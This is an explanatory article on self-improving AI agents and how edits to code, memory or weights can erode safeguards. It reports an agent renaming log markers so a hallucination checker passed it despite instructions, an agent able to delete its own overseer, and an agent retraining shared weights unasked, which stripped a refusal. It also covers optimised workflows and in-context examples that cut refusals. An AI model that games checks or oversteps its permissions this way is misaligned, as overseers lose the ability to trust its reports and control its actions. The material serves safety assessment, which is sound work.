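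Agents built on language models do not fit this picture. The model has no explicit u to consult before each edit, and in the systems described below, a separate loop runs each new version on a benchmark and favours those with high scores. The model may well propose careful edits, or decline to write a reckless one, but the loop compares versions by score, regardless of whether the older version would have approved of the newer one. If no task in the benchmark tests a safety rule, a version can lose the rule without lowering its score. If following the rule takes time or money, the version without it may score higher.

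### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, present an agent called SICA that can edit its whole codebase. One round works like this:

1. The newest version attempts a set of benchmark problems, and the loop stores its results in an archive.
2. The loop picks the best version so far.
3. That version looks through the archive, identifies one improvement and writes it into the code.
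4. The edited code becomes the newest version.

"Best" means the highest value of a utility formula, which for each problem is

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and the cost and time terms cannot fall below zero. If the agent runs out of time, the loop halves U.

The agent mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed. Over 15 rounds, the agent's success rate on a sample of 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. The run cost about $7,000. Many of the edits were routine improvements. For example, the first version could change a file only by overwriting all of it, and the agent soon wrote a tool that changed just the relevant lines. Scores did not rise steadily, and those for rounds 12 to 14 were 44%, 27% and 53%. In a second run, on mathematics and science questions, the agent improved little.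 One of the models it could call already did well on those questions by itself, and Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps hindered that model.

SICA includes a safeguard called the overseer, a separate model that checks on the agent every 30 seconds by default. It can send a message to an agent that gets stuck or strays from the task, and in serious cases it can stop the run. But the agent can rewrite the overseer's code, and the overseer's expense lowers U in the utility formula. If the overseer added 40 cents to the cost of a problem, deleting it would raise U by 0.25 × 0.40 / 10 = 0.01, as much as a gain of two percentage points in the score. Removing a precaution that takes 30 seconds would raise U by 0.025, as much as a gain of five points. The 40 cents and 30 seconds in these examples are made up, but the weights are SICA's.

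An overseer that rescues stuck runs may improve benchmark results enough to offset its cost, but a check that only prevents harm can't do so when none of the benchmark problems involves harm. To preserve such a check, SICA's formula would have to include a term for safety, or the check would have to be outside the code that the agent edits.

The agent's codebase also defines two of SICA's benchmarks, which test editing files and finding definitions in code. Anyone assessing a system like this should check whether the loop scores new versions with a copy of the tests that the agent cannot change.

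### The Darwin Gödel Machine

SICA always builds on its best version, so it can get stuck refining one design. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this by keeping a large archive of versions, good and mediocre, and building on any of them. It starts from a single simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round then has five steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** A version's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has. Every version in the archive keeps some chance.
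2. **Diagnose.** The parent analyses the logs of its own test runs and proposes one new feature.
3. **Edit.** The parent receives that proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code.
4. **Test in stages.** The new version first tries 10 problems. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. On SWE-bench, a version that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to another 140.
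5. **Store.** The version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

As an acceptance test, step 5 asks very little. The score matters mainly in step 1, where it affects which versions have offspring.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet over about two weeks. Performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. They also tested two reduced versions of the system. In one, the original agent wrote every edit, so improvements to the agent never helped with later edits, and the gains soon tapered off. The other had no archive and always edited the latest working version, so one poor edit made all the following ones harder.

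*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system that scored higher than these, solving 78.3% of a 60-problem subset of SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a different model, so the difference in scores doesn't measure progress in self-editing alone.

Two ancestors of the best version scored worse than their own parents. The agent in use may therefore contain code from these lower-scoring versions, and a reviewer who reads only the edits that set a new high score will miss some of what it inherited.

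Small details of the code also mattered. Zhang and colleagues compare different attempts at a tool for editing part of a file. One attempt replaced every occurrence of the old text. Another, which became version 24, replaced the text only if it occurred exactly once, and otherwise returned an error. Version 24 had many successful descendants. A one-sentence description such as "adds finer editing" would fit both tools.

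The improvements also carried over to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the problems when Zhang and colleagues ran it in the original program, and 59.5% when they ran it in the evolved one. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. An operator who replaces the model therefore keeps much of what the old model wrote into the program. The experiment measured only useful edits, but nothing in the method would prevent a harmful edit from carrying over too.

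Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of malicious behaviour in the agents, which they ran in isolated environments with time limits while monitoring performance and code changes. These precautions are reasonable for an experiment, but reviewing code changes is a poor way to find out whether an agent has begun to refuse fewer requests. They also warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

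### A perfect score from removing markers

The clearest case of an edit that defeated its purpose comes from an attempt to make the agent more honest. With a very long context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool request and its result as plain text, without calling any tool. In one log, it reported that six database tests had all passed in 0.001 seconds, though none had run. The invented result stayed in the agent's context. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later treated its code as having passed.

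Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 rounds with a new score for how well each version avoided this fault. Each version attempted three SWE-bench problems and could earn up to 2 points on each. It earned one point if its log showed no invented tool use, and a second if it had also used a tool in every call to the model.

To tell real tool use from invented tool use, the program wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool ran. A checker then searched the model's own text for those markers. If it found one, the model had imitated a tool call.

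Version 96 scored 1.67, the average an agent would get by scoring 2 points on two problems and 1 on a third. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use so that the program could detect invented results, which it then deleted from the model's text. The model could still invent results, but the agent was less likely to act on them. Zhang and colleagues count this as a partial solution without cheating.

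Version 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits. Simplified, the decisive edit was this:

```
before:   add to log:  TOOL_USED_MARKER: (name of tool)
after:    add to log:  tool_invocation:  (name of tool)
```

A comment in the new code describes the change as "Use structured format instead of text markers". Without the markers, the checker had nothing to find, so it passed every log even though the model still invented tool results. The agent had been explicitly told to leave the markers alone.

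It is unclear from the code whether the model meant to deceive the checker or was tidying up the log and forgot the instruction. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agent while it edited itself, so it couldn't read how the score worked, although the instruction about the markers was a partial hint. They report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible, which suggests that some versions used that information. The motive doesn't affect selection, because removing the markers by accident earns the same 2.0 as removing them on purpose, and the same advantage when the loop next chooses a parent.

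The researchers hid the checker from the agent and prevented the agent from changing the archive or the rule for choosing parents. But the agent could still edit the code that wrote the log, which the checker depended on. A more robust design would use a separate program that the agent cannot edit to record each tool run, and would compare the model's text with that record.

In-context reward hacking on a single problem ends when that problem is finished, but every descendant of version 114 would inherit the altered log. The edit also removes the evidence an assessor needs to detect the original fault. The researchers caught the edit because the archive kept every version and its changes, so they could trace the perfect score to the lines that produced it. From the scores alone, they would have preferred version 114 to the more honest version 96.

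### Who controls the test

Later systems differ in how much of this arrangement the agent can change. *Generalized Agent Iteration* (Yuan, 2026) sorts them by whether the procedure that improves the agent is part of the agent, and whether the standard for judging the agent has a basis outside it. Without that outside basis, the system's goals can drift.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, first described in 2025, keeps an outside standard but changes how the loop picks a parent. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), it judges a version by how well its family of descendants performs. Suppose version A solves 40% of problems and its descendants average 30%, while version B solves 35% and its descendants average 45%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would lean towards A because of its own score, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine towards B because of its descendants' scores. The Huxley-Gödel Machine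 uses each family's successes and failures to estimate a range of plausible success rates, draws one rate at random for each family and expands the family with the highest draw. A family with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so its draw can still be the highest.

A theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true long-run productivity of every family could simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can only estimate that productivity, which it measures by benchmark success. It comes closer to choosing rewrites that help in the long run, but a safety rule that no benchmark problem tests is no better protected than before.

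In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system's developers wrote the mechanism that generates instructions for each self-edit, and the agent cannot alter it. *Hyperagents* (2026) presents DGM-Hyperagents, which makes this mechanism editable too, with the aim of improving at tasks other than coding. A reviewer of such a system has to examine how it selects its next changes as well as the changes it has already made.

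The Red Queen Gödel Machine also lets the evaluation develop along with the agent. Alex Iacob, who led the work, argues in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) that a fixed test limits the agent, which stops improving once it has learned everything the test can distinguish. That is a good reason to make the test harder over time, but scores from June and December may then measure different things, so anyone checking for a change in values needs a second test that stays the same.

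Other work tries to stop agents from fitting their program too closely to the benchmark. *RRSI* (Lee, 2026) limits how many edits a new version can bundle together, uses a critic to screen out edits that would help only on the benchmark, and has a "pruner" delete changes that are too small, too expensive or no longer useful. The system gained up to 14.1 points on the problems it trained against, but at most 4.7 on five benchmarks of other kinds. Pruning makes the program shorter and easier to review. But an approval step that never fires during testing could look like a change that is no longer useful, so the operator should exempt such steps from pruning.

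*Reglos* (Liu, November 2026) applied similar ideas to a personal memory agent. A coding agent reads records of failures and proposes patches to the program that turns the user's stored history into context. A critic from a different model family then checks each patch for benchmark gaming. Once the program reaches a fixed form, an unchanging evaluator decides whether to accept further patches. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, Reglos scored 87.2% on LongMemEval-S, a test of long-term memory.

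Reglos is less ambitious than the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the agent that writes the patches does not rewrite itself. A critic like the one in Reglos might have detected the missing markers, and a critic from another model family is less likely to miss the same problems as the editor. But gaming a benchmark is a different fault from weakening a safety rule, so a critic that checks for the first may miss the second.

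| System | What the agent can rewrite | What decides which versions continue |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Everything, including its goal | A proof of benefit by the present goal |
| SICA | Its whole codebase, including the overseer | Benchmark score, cost and time |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code, but not the archive or the choice of parents | Benchmark score and number of working offspring |
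| DGM-Hyperagents | Its own code and the mechanism that proposes edits | Results on the chosen tasks |
| Reglos | The program that turns memory into context | A critic from another model family and a fixed evaluator |

### Picking the best of three answers

None of these coding results includes a measurement of refusals before and after the rewriting. Shao and colleagues made one for a related system, AFlow, a search program that improves an agent's workflow by trying variations written as code. They started it with a one-step workflow, in which Qwen2.5-72B wrote an answer, and ran it for 20 rounds on HumanEval's short programming problems. Then they gave the first workflow and the best one the same requests for malicious code that they had used on SE-Agent.

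| | One-step workflow | Optimised workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Produced the harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The optimised workflow has the model write three answers independently and then choose the best. Many programmers would do the same for a coding problem, since three attempts are more likely to include a correct answer than one. But if the request is for malware and the model refuses in one attempt and complies in another, it can then choose the answer that complied.

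If the model refuses 36.3% of the time on each attempt, independently of the others, it refuses on all three only 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time. A final step that always chose an answer over a refusal would then account for almost the entire drop in refusals, even if the model's refusal rate on each attempt had not changed.

But the attempts were probably not independent. Shao and colleagues used a setting that makes the model's outputs vary little, and a model that refuses a request once will usually refuse it again. In that case the refusal rate should have stayed well above 4.8%. Other instructions in the optimised workflow may also have made each attempt more compliant. Running the workflow's answer-writing step once per request, without the final choice, would test this.

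The choice also made the harmful answers worse. In one example, the final step rejected a program that only printed messages to simulate an attack and chose a more complete one that really communicated with an attacker's server. When the researchers instructed this step to consider safety, refusals recovered only to 13.1%, and harmful code fell to 77.5%. One would expect this if the final step often had no refusal left to choose.

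By the definition used here, this is a value-relevant change, since the agent now carries out requests that it used to refuse. But the workflow contains no statement about values, and the weights are the same. The evidence comes from one optimised workflow and one model, which refused little to begin with, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other systems. Making several attempts and having a model choose among them is a common step. The Darwin Gödel Machine also came up with it, and was scored only on the problems it solved.

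### When the weights change too

In all these systems, the developers chose to keep the model's weights fixed. Zhang and colleagues can imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but they left this out because training is expensive. Others have since combined changes to an agent's program with changes to its weights. In *SIA*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directs both kinds of change to an agent that runs on gpt-oss-120b, an open model.

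When an agent trains its own model, gradient updates can change its behavior directly. Shao and colleagues tested models trained on tasks that the models had generated themselves. All became less safe, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers measured the safety of two small Qwen models every ten steps over 200 training steps. It declined steadily, whereas in their simulation of a service agent's memory it collapsed suddenly. SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, began carrying out harmful instructions it had previously refused and was no longer cautious about phishing sites. An extra round of safety training on one of the models raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

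In those experiments, people had set out to train the model. In September 2026, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, by the security company Irregular, described a case where nobody had asked for any training. In its experiments, two copies of one open model ran on the same system, both loaded from the same file of weights. One copy powered a coding agent. The other powered an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language called "kelp", and it got every test query wrong.

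Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to make the application handle their queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training, but the agent had access to the weights and training tools and could deploy a new model. It identified the model as the cause of the errors, trained it and replaced the shared file. The application and every later session of the coding agent then ran on the new model.

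The agent had a sound reason to train the model, which didn't know the language, but the setting also encouraged training. Irregular found that agents were more likely to propose training when the tools and weights were available, and less likely when the application offered a clear fix in ordinary code. Capable models proposed training even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole replacement. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a routine repair can lead to new weights, but weaker evidence of how often that would happen in a company's systems.

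Irregular also showed that a model changed in this way could absorb sensitive information and later repeat it without access to the source. In another demonstration, the agent's training removed a refusal the model had learned. Every service that used the shared model then lost that refusal, including services unrelated to the original repair. Reviewing the agent's notes, skills and program would not reveal the loss, because it could happen without changing any of them.

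Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may modify a model and who evaluates and approves the result. In the kelp system, the simplest protection would be to make the weights file read-only for the coding agent and require a person to approve any new model before it goes into service.

An operator who hosts a model can check that its weights are unchanged by computing a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the weights file does. The operator then compares it with the checksum recorded when the agent was tested. The comparison takes minutes and should run from an account that the agent cannot use. Looking for training jobs is not enough, because a program with write access to the file can change the weights without any gradient update, for instance by averaging them with another model's.

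## How far text alone can move a frozen model

An operator who checks that the weights are unchanged may conclude that the agent still has the values it had when it passed its safety tests. The reasoning runs like this:

1. An agent's values lie in the weights of its model.
2. The weights do not change after deployment.
3. So the agent's values do not change after deployment.

SE-Agent's refusals fell sharply after three rounds of bug fixing, even though its weights did not change. This counts against the conclusion, so at least one premise must be false or mean less than it seems to.

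### The two premises

The second premise is usually true. Most agents run on frozen models because, according to *Memento-Skills*, continually updating a model's parameters is expensive and complex. The exceptions are agents that retrain or replace their own model, and a checksum of the parameters would detect that change.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what "values" means. If it means everything the weights determine, which is the probability of each action in every possible context, the premise is true by definition, but it follows only that the function π_θ has not changed. If it means what the agent refuses, risks and trades off when it works, the premise is false, because that conduct comes from π_θ(action | task, s_t), which depends on the saved state s_t as well as on θ.

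Suppose a customer asks the kitchenware agent for a refund on day 40, ten days too late. The percentages here are invented.

| Notes in the context | Chance that the agent refuses |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| "Offer a refund early when a customer is upset." | 70% |
| "Late returns are fine if the customer explains." | 15% |

The weights fix every number in this table, so the table is the same in January and in June. But if in March the agent writes the note about late returns, it moves to a different row and its refusal rate drops from 98% to 15%. The argument is flawed because an unchanged table doesn't mean the agent has stayed on the first row.

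### One fixed mapping

A defender of the argument can accept all this and make the more careful claim that a frozen model is a single fixed mapping from contexts to actions, so new text only selects among responses the model already had. This is correct, and it means that an assessor with a copy of the agent's context can reproduce its behaviour, apart from chance, without knowing how that context came about. It also suggests that notes cannot give a model an ability it has no machinery for.

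Safety tests sample only a tiny part of the mapping from text to behavior. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible notes files of 200 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the meaningful ones still far outnumber any set of tests. Even very short texts can produce many different responses. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) gave LLaMA-7B, an older open model, each of its 32,000 tokens as the entire prompt, and it produced 24,426 different completions.

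Testers do not need to try every context if the untested ones resemble the tested ones. Self-editing weakens that resemblance because tests often start with empty notes, which the agent later fills. The notes it writes are also not a random sample of possible notes. If the update rule keeps whatever raised a score, and the score rewards some kind of bad conduct, repeated updates will tend to move the agent towards contexts that produce that conduct.

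*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that a model can behave well on the prompts used to test it and badly on others. The paper tests remedies, such as mixing in harmless training data, on models that learned from a narrow set of bad examples. Afterwards the models behaved well on standard evaluations and on simple questions such as how to make a quick buck. But when the evaluations included cues from the original training, the models again did egregious things that their training examples had never contained. Good answers to standard questions therefore can't rule out hidden bad behavior, although the result doesn't show that an ordinary model, without such bad training, would behave similarly.

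Knowing that the model "already had" a response is also not very reassuring, because models learn from enormous collections of text that include fraudsters' letters and working malware. Safety training makes such outputs unlikely in the contexts it covers, but they may remain likely in others.

### Context as an implicit weight change

The argument also assumes that changing the text is a lesser kind of change than altering the weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two can be mathematically equivalent in transformers, the design behind most large language models.

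A transformer is a stack of blocks. In each block, a layer called attention first mixes information from earlier tokens into a vector (a list of numbers) for the current token. A small network then processes that vector, starting by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be the vector that attention produces without some piece of text, and a + Δa the vector it produces with that text. For a simplified block, the equivalence requires a weight change ΔW such that

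(W + ΔW)a = W(a + Δa)

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves ΔW a = W Δa. This formula satisfies it:

ΔW = (W Δa) aᵀ / |a|²

We can check this by multiplying ΔW by a. Since aᵀa = |a|², the lengths cancel and W Δa remains. ΔW is a rank-one matrix: all its columns are multiples of one vector, here W Δa. Dherin and colleagues prove that no smaller change to W gives the same match. The size of ΔW is |W Δa| / |a|, so text that causes a larger shift in the attention output implies a larger change to W.

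Here is the calculation for a very small block:

```
W = | 2  0 |      a = (1, 0)      Δa = (0, 1)
    | 0  1 |

Without the text:   W a        = (2, 0)
With the text:      W (a + Δa) = W (1, 1) = (2, 1)

W Δa = (0, 1)  and  |a|² = 1,  so

ΔW = | 0 | (1  0)  =  | 0  0 |
     | 1 |            | 1  0 |

Changed weights, no text:

(W + ΔW) a = | 2  0 | | 1 |  =  | 2 |
             | 1  1 | | 0 |     | 1 |
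```

The block gives (2, 1) whether it reads the text or has the changed weights.

But the change works only for this query. Suppose another query gives a = (0, 1), and the text shifts it by the same Δa = (0, 1). With the text, the block computes W(0, 2) = (0, 2). The formula now gives a ΔW with a 1 in the bottom right corner instead of the bottom left. Adding the first ΔW to W would produce (0, 1), the same output as with no text. In general, a ΔW made for one vector has no effect on vectors at right angles to it.

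The implied change also disappears when the scaffold stops loading the note, because Δa is then 0 and therefore ΔW = 0. A gradient update, by contrast, leaves one new matrix that applies to every query until somebody replaces it.

Real blocks also add their input back to their output, which requires a second correction besides ΔW. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to later blocks, every position in the text and a common rescaling step. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended it to the designs of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and other current models. In one test, the researchers asked Gemma 3 to give a weather forecast for Mars as a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and recomputed the weights before every token.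 With a numerically stable version of the method, the altered model chose the same token at every step as the original model with the prompt.

For any single token, a frozen model with notes can match a model with different weights and no notes. Unchanged weights are therefore no reason to expect only small changes in behaviour. Dherin and colleagues stress that the computer never changes the weights, so the model is not training itself. They also write the equivalent weight changes as steps of gradient descent, but point out that any series of additive changes can be written that way. Their evidence that the steps resemble real training comes from small transformers that learned linear regression.

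They also tried to turn the temporary changes into a lasting one. For a one-layer transformer, they fitted a single fixed matrix to the changes implied by up to 100 queries. As they used more queries, the matrix came closer to reproducing the context's effect on new queries. The match was only approximate because, in general, no single matrix can reproduce that effect exactly for every query.

The formula converts a shift of any size into a matrix, so an operator can't use it to predict how much a note will alter refusals. Even a small shift may turn a refusal into compliance if the two were almost equally likely.

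### What prompts cannot do

Petrov and colleagues studied the limits of prefix-tuning, which inserts adjustable vectors in front of the input at every layer of a frozen model. Every prompt placed before the input corresponds to some prefix, but many prefixes don't correspond to any words. So anything a prefix can't do, a prompt in the same place can't do either.

Attention divides a total share of 1 among the tokens it reads. Suppose that a layer gives "parcel" a share of 0.6 and "customer" 0.4. If a prefix takes half the total, the shares become 0.3 and 0.2, and the ratio is still three to two. In general:

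new share = old share × (1 − share taken by the prefix)

Within that layer, a prefix cannot make the model attend more to "customer" than to "parcel". A prefix of one vector can only shrink the layer's normal output and add a multiple of one constant vector. The restriction is looser in later layers because their input already includes that addition. Even there, Petrov and colleagues show that training can change attention in ways a prefix cannot. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes altered attention patterns considerably in language models, and longer prefixes altered them more, so the limit on a single layer is a poor guide to a whole model.

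Petrov and colleagues also trained small transformers on number tasks, then searched for the best prefix for another task.

| Task for the prefix | What the model had learned before | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort in descending order | Sorting in ascending order only | 0% |
| Sort in descending order | Four tasks, including this one | 90% |
| Sort in ascending order, then add 1 | The two steps, as separate tasks | 93% |
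| Replace each number with its count in the list | Four other tasks | 1% |

Training all the weights raised the first result from 0% to 85%. On the counting task, changing a small number of weights gave 92%, while a prefix with the same number of adjustable values gave 0% in the same model. Prefixes could bring out or combine skills from training, but they failed to teach these new ones.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a related limit. Training fixes how a model updates its predictions as it reads, and a prompt can only work through that procedure. For example, no prompt can turn a model trained on coins of every possible bias into an ideal predictor for a mixture of just two kinds of coin. A run of heads and tails can move the model's estimate of the bias close to one value, but it can't make the model predict as if only two particular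 values were possible.

These limits offer little protection against changes relevant to an agent's values, because an agent needs no new skill to stop refusing. If a model can both write a program and decline to write it, a prompt only has to make one response more likely. Petrov and colleagues similarly conclude that if prompts cannot create new bad behaviour, the success of jailbreaks suggests that safety training masks undesirable skills without removing them.

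Their experiments used toy models and leave open how far the limits apply to large ones. The proofs cover text placed before the content and may not apply to ordinary text placed after it. Many agents retrieve memories after reading the user's request, so the theorem may not cover those memories.

The length of the text matters too. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that a short prompt has little average effect on a sufficiently long answer. They also prove that a prompt far longer than the answer can have the opposite problem, where the model tends to give the same answer to all questions that share a length and a last token. Both theorems apply only beyond some length that depends on the model, and a real notes file may never reach it.

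An agent also cannot keep adding text forever, because its context is finite, so the scaffold or model has to decide what to drop. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites work by Zahn and Chana in which condensing the context lost 60% of the facts and silently removed constraints on behaviour. A finite context therefore may not limit drift, since condensing it can remove the rule against a bad habit as easily as the habit itself.

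### A few bad examples in the context

Safety training counteracts harmful text in the context, but how strongly varies greatly between models. The best evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training a model to write insecure code. The model also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment*.

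Afonin and colleagues then reported the same effect from examples in the context, without any gradient update. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Afonin group's explanation as a conflict between safety and following the context. Instructions to prioritise the context strengthened the effect.

Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one that tested `SOUL.md`, asked whether the harmful text itself causes the effect or whether the model has to treat it as behaviour to continue. They put eight reckless answers about money, or eight about extreme sports, in the context as either demonstrations or documents. In the demonstrations, each answer followed a user's question, and the prompt ended with an empty slot for the next answer. The documents presented the same answers as excerpts to consult.

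The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then answered 64 other questions. The researchers did this with ten separate sets of eight examples, which gave 640 answers for each combination of subject and form. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which answers were coherent but misaligned. With the financial examples, these made up 30.6% of answers for demonstrations and 0.6% for documents. With the sports examples, they made up 32.3% and 0.8%.

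Some of the 64 questions covered subjects similar to those in the examples. But on the 35 questions with no connection to money, danger, health, crime or people in distress, demonstrations still produced misaligned answers 28.6% and 31.4% of the time. When asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model advised the user to cut off all contact with friends and family at home. Human raters who did not know which form the model had read found a similar gap.

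A further test used one set of financial answers and changed only how the prompt presented them.

| Form of the eight answers | Misaligned answers to other questions |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Log of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that style | 52.3% |
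| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The same instruction produced no misaligned answers when the documents were safe rather than harmful. So in this test, the model gave misaligned answers only when it had both harmful content and an instruction to continue it.

A self-editing agent can easily supply the invitation, because its scaffold often includes instructions to reuse what worked before. Its memory may also contain harmful content, depending on its past. These results don't explain the fall in SE-Agent's refusals, since SE-Agent's lessons came from ordinary bug fixes. The measures also differed, as Liu and colleagues counted bad answers to harmless questions, while the SE-Agent test counted refusals of harmful requests.

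The labeled source of a memory can also matter. With the instruction to continue, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when the financial examples appeared as its own earlier replies, but only 1.0% when they appeared as tool output. Gemini's rates were 52.4% and 44.8%, respectively. A scaffold that replays an agent's past answers as its own turns may therefore be riskier than one that returns them as tool output, at least for some models.

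In a test closer to agent memory, Gemini received eight documents retrieved from a collection that was half harmful and half safe. When the prompt treated the documents as evidence, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of finance questions and 2.6% of sports questions. When the prompt asked it to follow the behaviour in the documents, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. The effect spread much less to unrelated subjects. On the full set of 64 questions, the financial documents led to misaligned answers 2.7% of the time, and the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. An assessor should therefore look for change first in the subject area of the stored examples.

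### Which models resist

Models differed far more than a single headline rate suggests. These are the results for eight financial demonstrations.

| Model | Misaligned answers | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.6% | 640 |
| Grok 4.1 | 10.9% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.6% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 32 |

The last three models also gave no misaligned answers after demonstrations of false beliefs. But a model that gives misaligned answers 9% of the time would have about a 5% chance of giving none in 32 answers, so these zeros do not show that the models are immune.

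The evidence that newer models resist better is mixed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models for emergent misalignment after extra training. The two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, but the pattern did not hold across all eight. That study changed the weights, so it is weak evidence about the effect of text in the context. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the older open models mostly refused to follow the bad examples or became incoherent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most susceptible.

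More bad examples do not always cause more bad behaviour. Gemini gave misaligned answers 40.6% of the time after two financial demonstrations and 39.7% after eight, but 7.8% after 64, as refusals became more common, possibly because a long run of reckless answers looks more like an attack. This test used only one series of examples, so the particular examples or the length of the prompt could also explain the decline.

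A higher-priority instruction could restore good behaviour completely in some cases. Liu and colleagues added a system message to prompts that told Gemini to imitate the harmful answers, describing the material as untrusted evidence. The share of misaligned answers, which had been between 40% and 56% across four tests, fell to zero in all four, with 105 answers in each. The attacks were fixed in advance, so a persistent attacker, or a loop that keeps rewriting its notes, might still find wording that overcomes the instruction.

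### How much change to expect

Most agents collect preferences and work notes, and few collect reckless advice. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) measured how saved information about a user changed a model's written reasoning on questions with no checkable answer. The effect size, Cohen's d, ranged from about 0.35 to 0.98 across models. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. If both groups follow a bell curve, a random result from the higher group beats one from the lower group about 60% of the time when d is 0.35 and about 76% of the time when d is 0.98, compared with 50% when there is no effect. These shifts in reasoning are noticeable but not necessarily harmful.

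*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar effect on actions. Biased memories changed how every tested model used its tools, even when only a small fraction of the retrieved memories was biased. Memory systems often stored a preference as a general instruction, without the personal circumstances behind it. For example, "Nadia wants the cheapest flour this month because money is tight" could become "Choose the cheapest supplier".

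The change in an agent's behavior can therefore range from nothing measurable to a reversal of its usual response, as it did in the earlier experiments with skills and staged memories. The size of the change depends on the model, the wording around the memory and how well the memory matches the request, so an average from another system predicts it poorly.

Each of these results is a lower bound on how far text can move the model tested. If one note cuts refusals by 45 points, another might cut them further. Similarly, a model that stays safe under a thousand notes might still fail under a different one.

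Theory has not supplied an upper bound either. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that a suitable prompt can make even an untrained one-layer attention network approximate a very wide class of functions. But their prompts consist of specially constructed vectors, and ordinary words cannot produce every vector. For ordinary text, Yu and colleagues prove that no fixed transformer can solve every possible task with a prompt of practical length. So text prompts have limits, but the theorem doesn't identify which harmful actions a particular model can't be prompted to take.

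Yu and colleagues also show why such a list would be hard to produce. They prove that, even for a single question, it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt up to a given length makes a given transformer produce a required answer with high enough probability. Anyone can check a proposed prompt quickly, but no known method is fast in every case at finding one or showing that none exists. An assessor faces this kind of problem when asking whether any notes file could make an agent approve an improper refund. The theorem concerns the hardest cases, so a search may well find a harmful note for a real model within minutes. If the search fails, the assessor still can't conclude that no such note exists.

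Testing one known notes file takes far fewer requests than testing every file the agent might write. By a standard statistical bound, about 740 randomly chosen requests are enough to estimate how often an agent with a particular file refuses, to within five percentage points and with 95% confidence. The requests must resemble those the agent will receive. Yu and colleagues give a bound that covers all prompts up to a chosen length. For notes of up to 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, their formula requires about 37 million test requests for the same precision. A sharper formula could lower that number, but the guarantee would still have to cover every file the agent could write, including the many it never will.

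## Testing whether edits have changed the agent's values

To test whether an agent's edits have changed its values, an assessor gives the same requests to the same model with and without the agent's saved state, then compares the behavior. Differences can also come from chance, a longer prompt or an unannounced change of model, so the comparison needs several controls.

### The procedure

1. Fix the model version, along with the instructions, tools and sampling settings. If another company hosts the model, record the exact version name, because a general name may point to a newer model next month.
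2. Copy the whole saved state, including working files, and test only a read-only copy. Otherwise the agent may write notes about the test, and later requests will reach a different agent from earlier ones.
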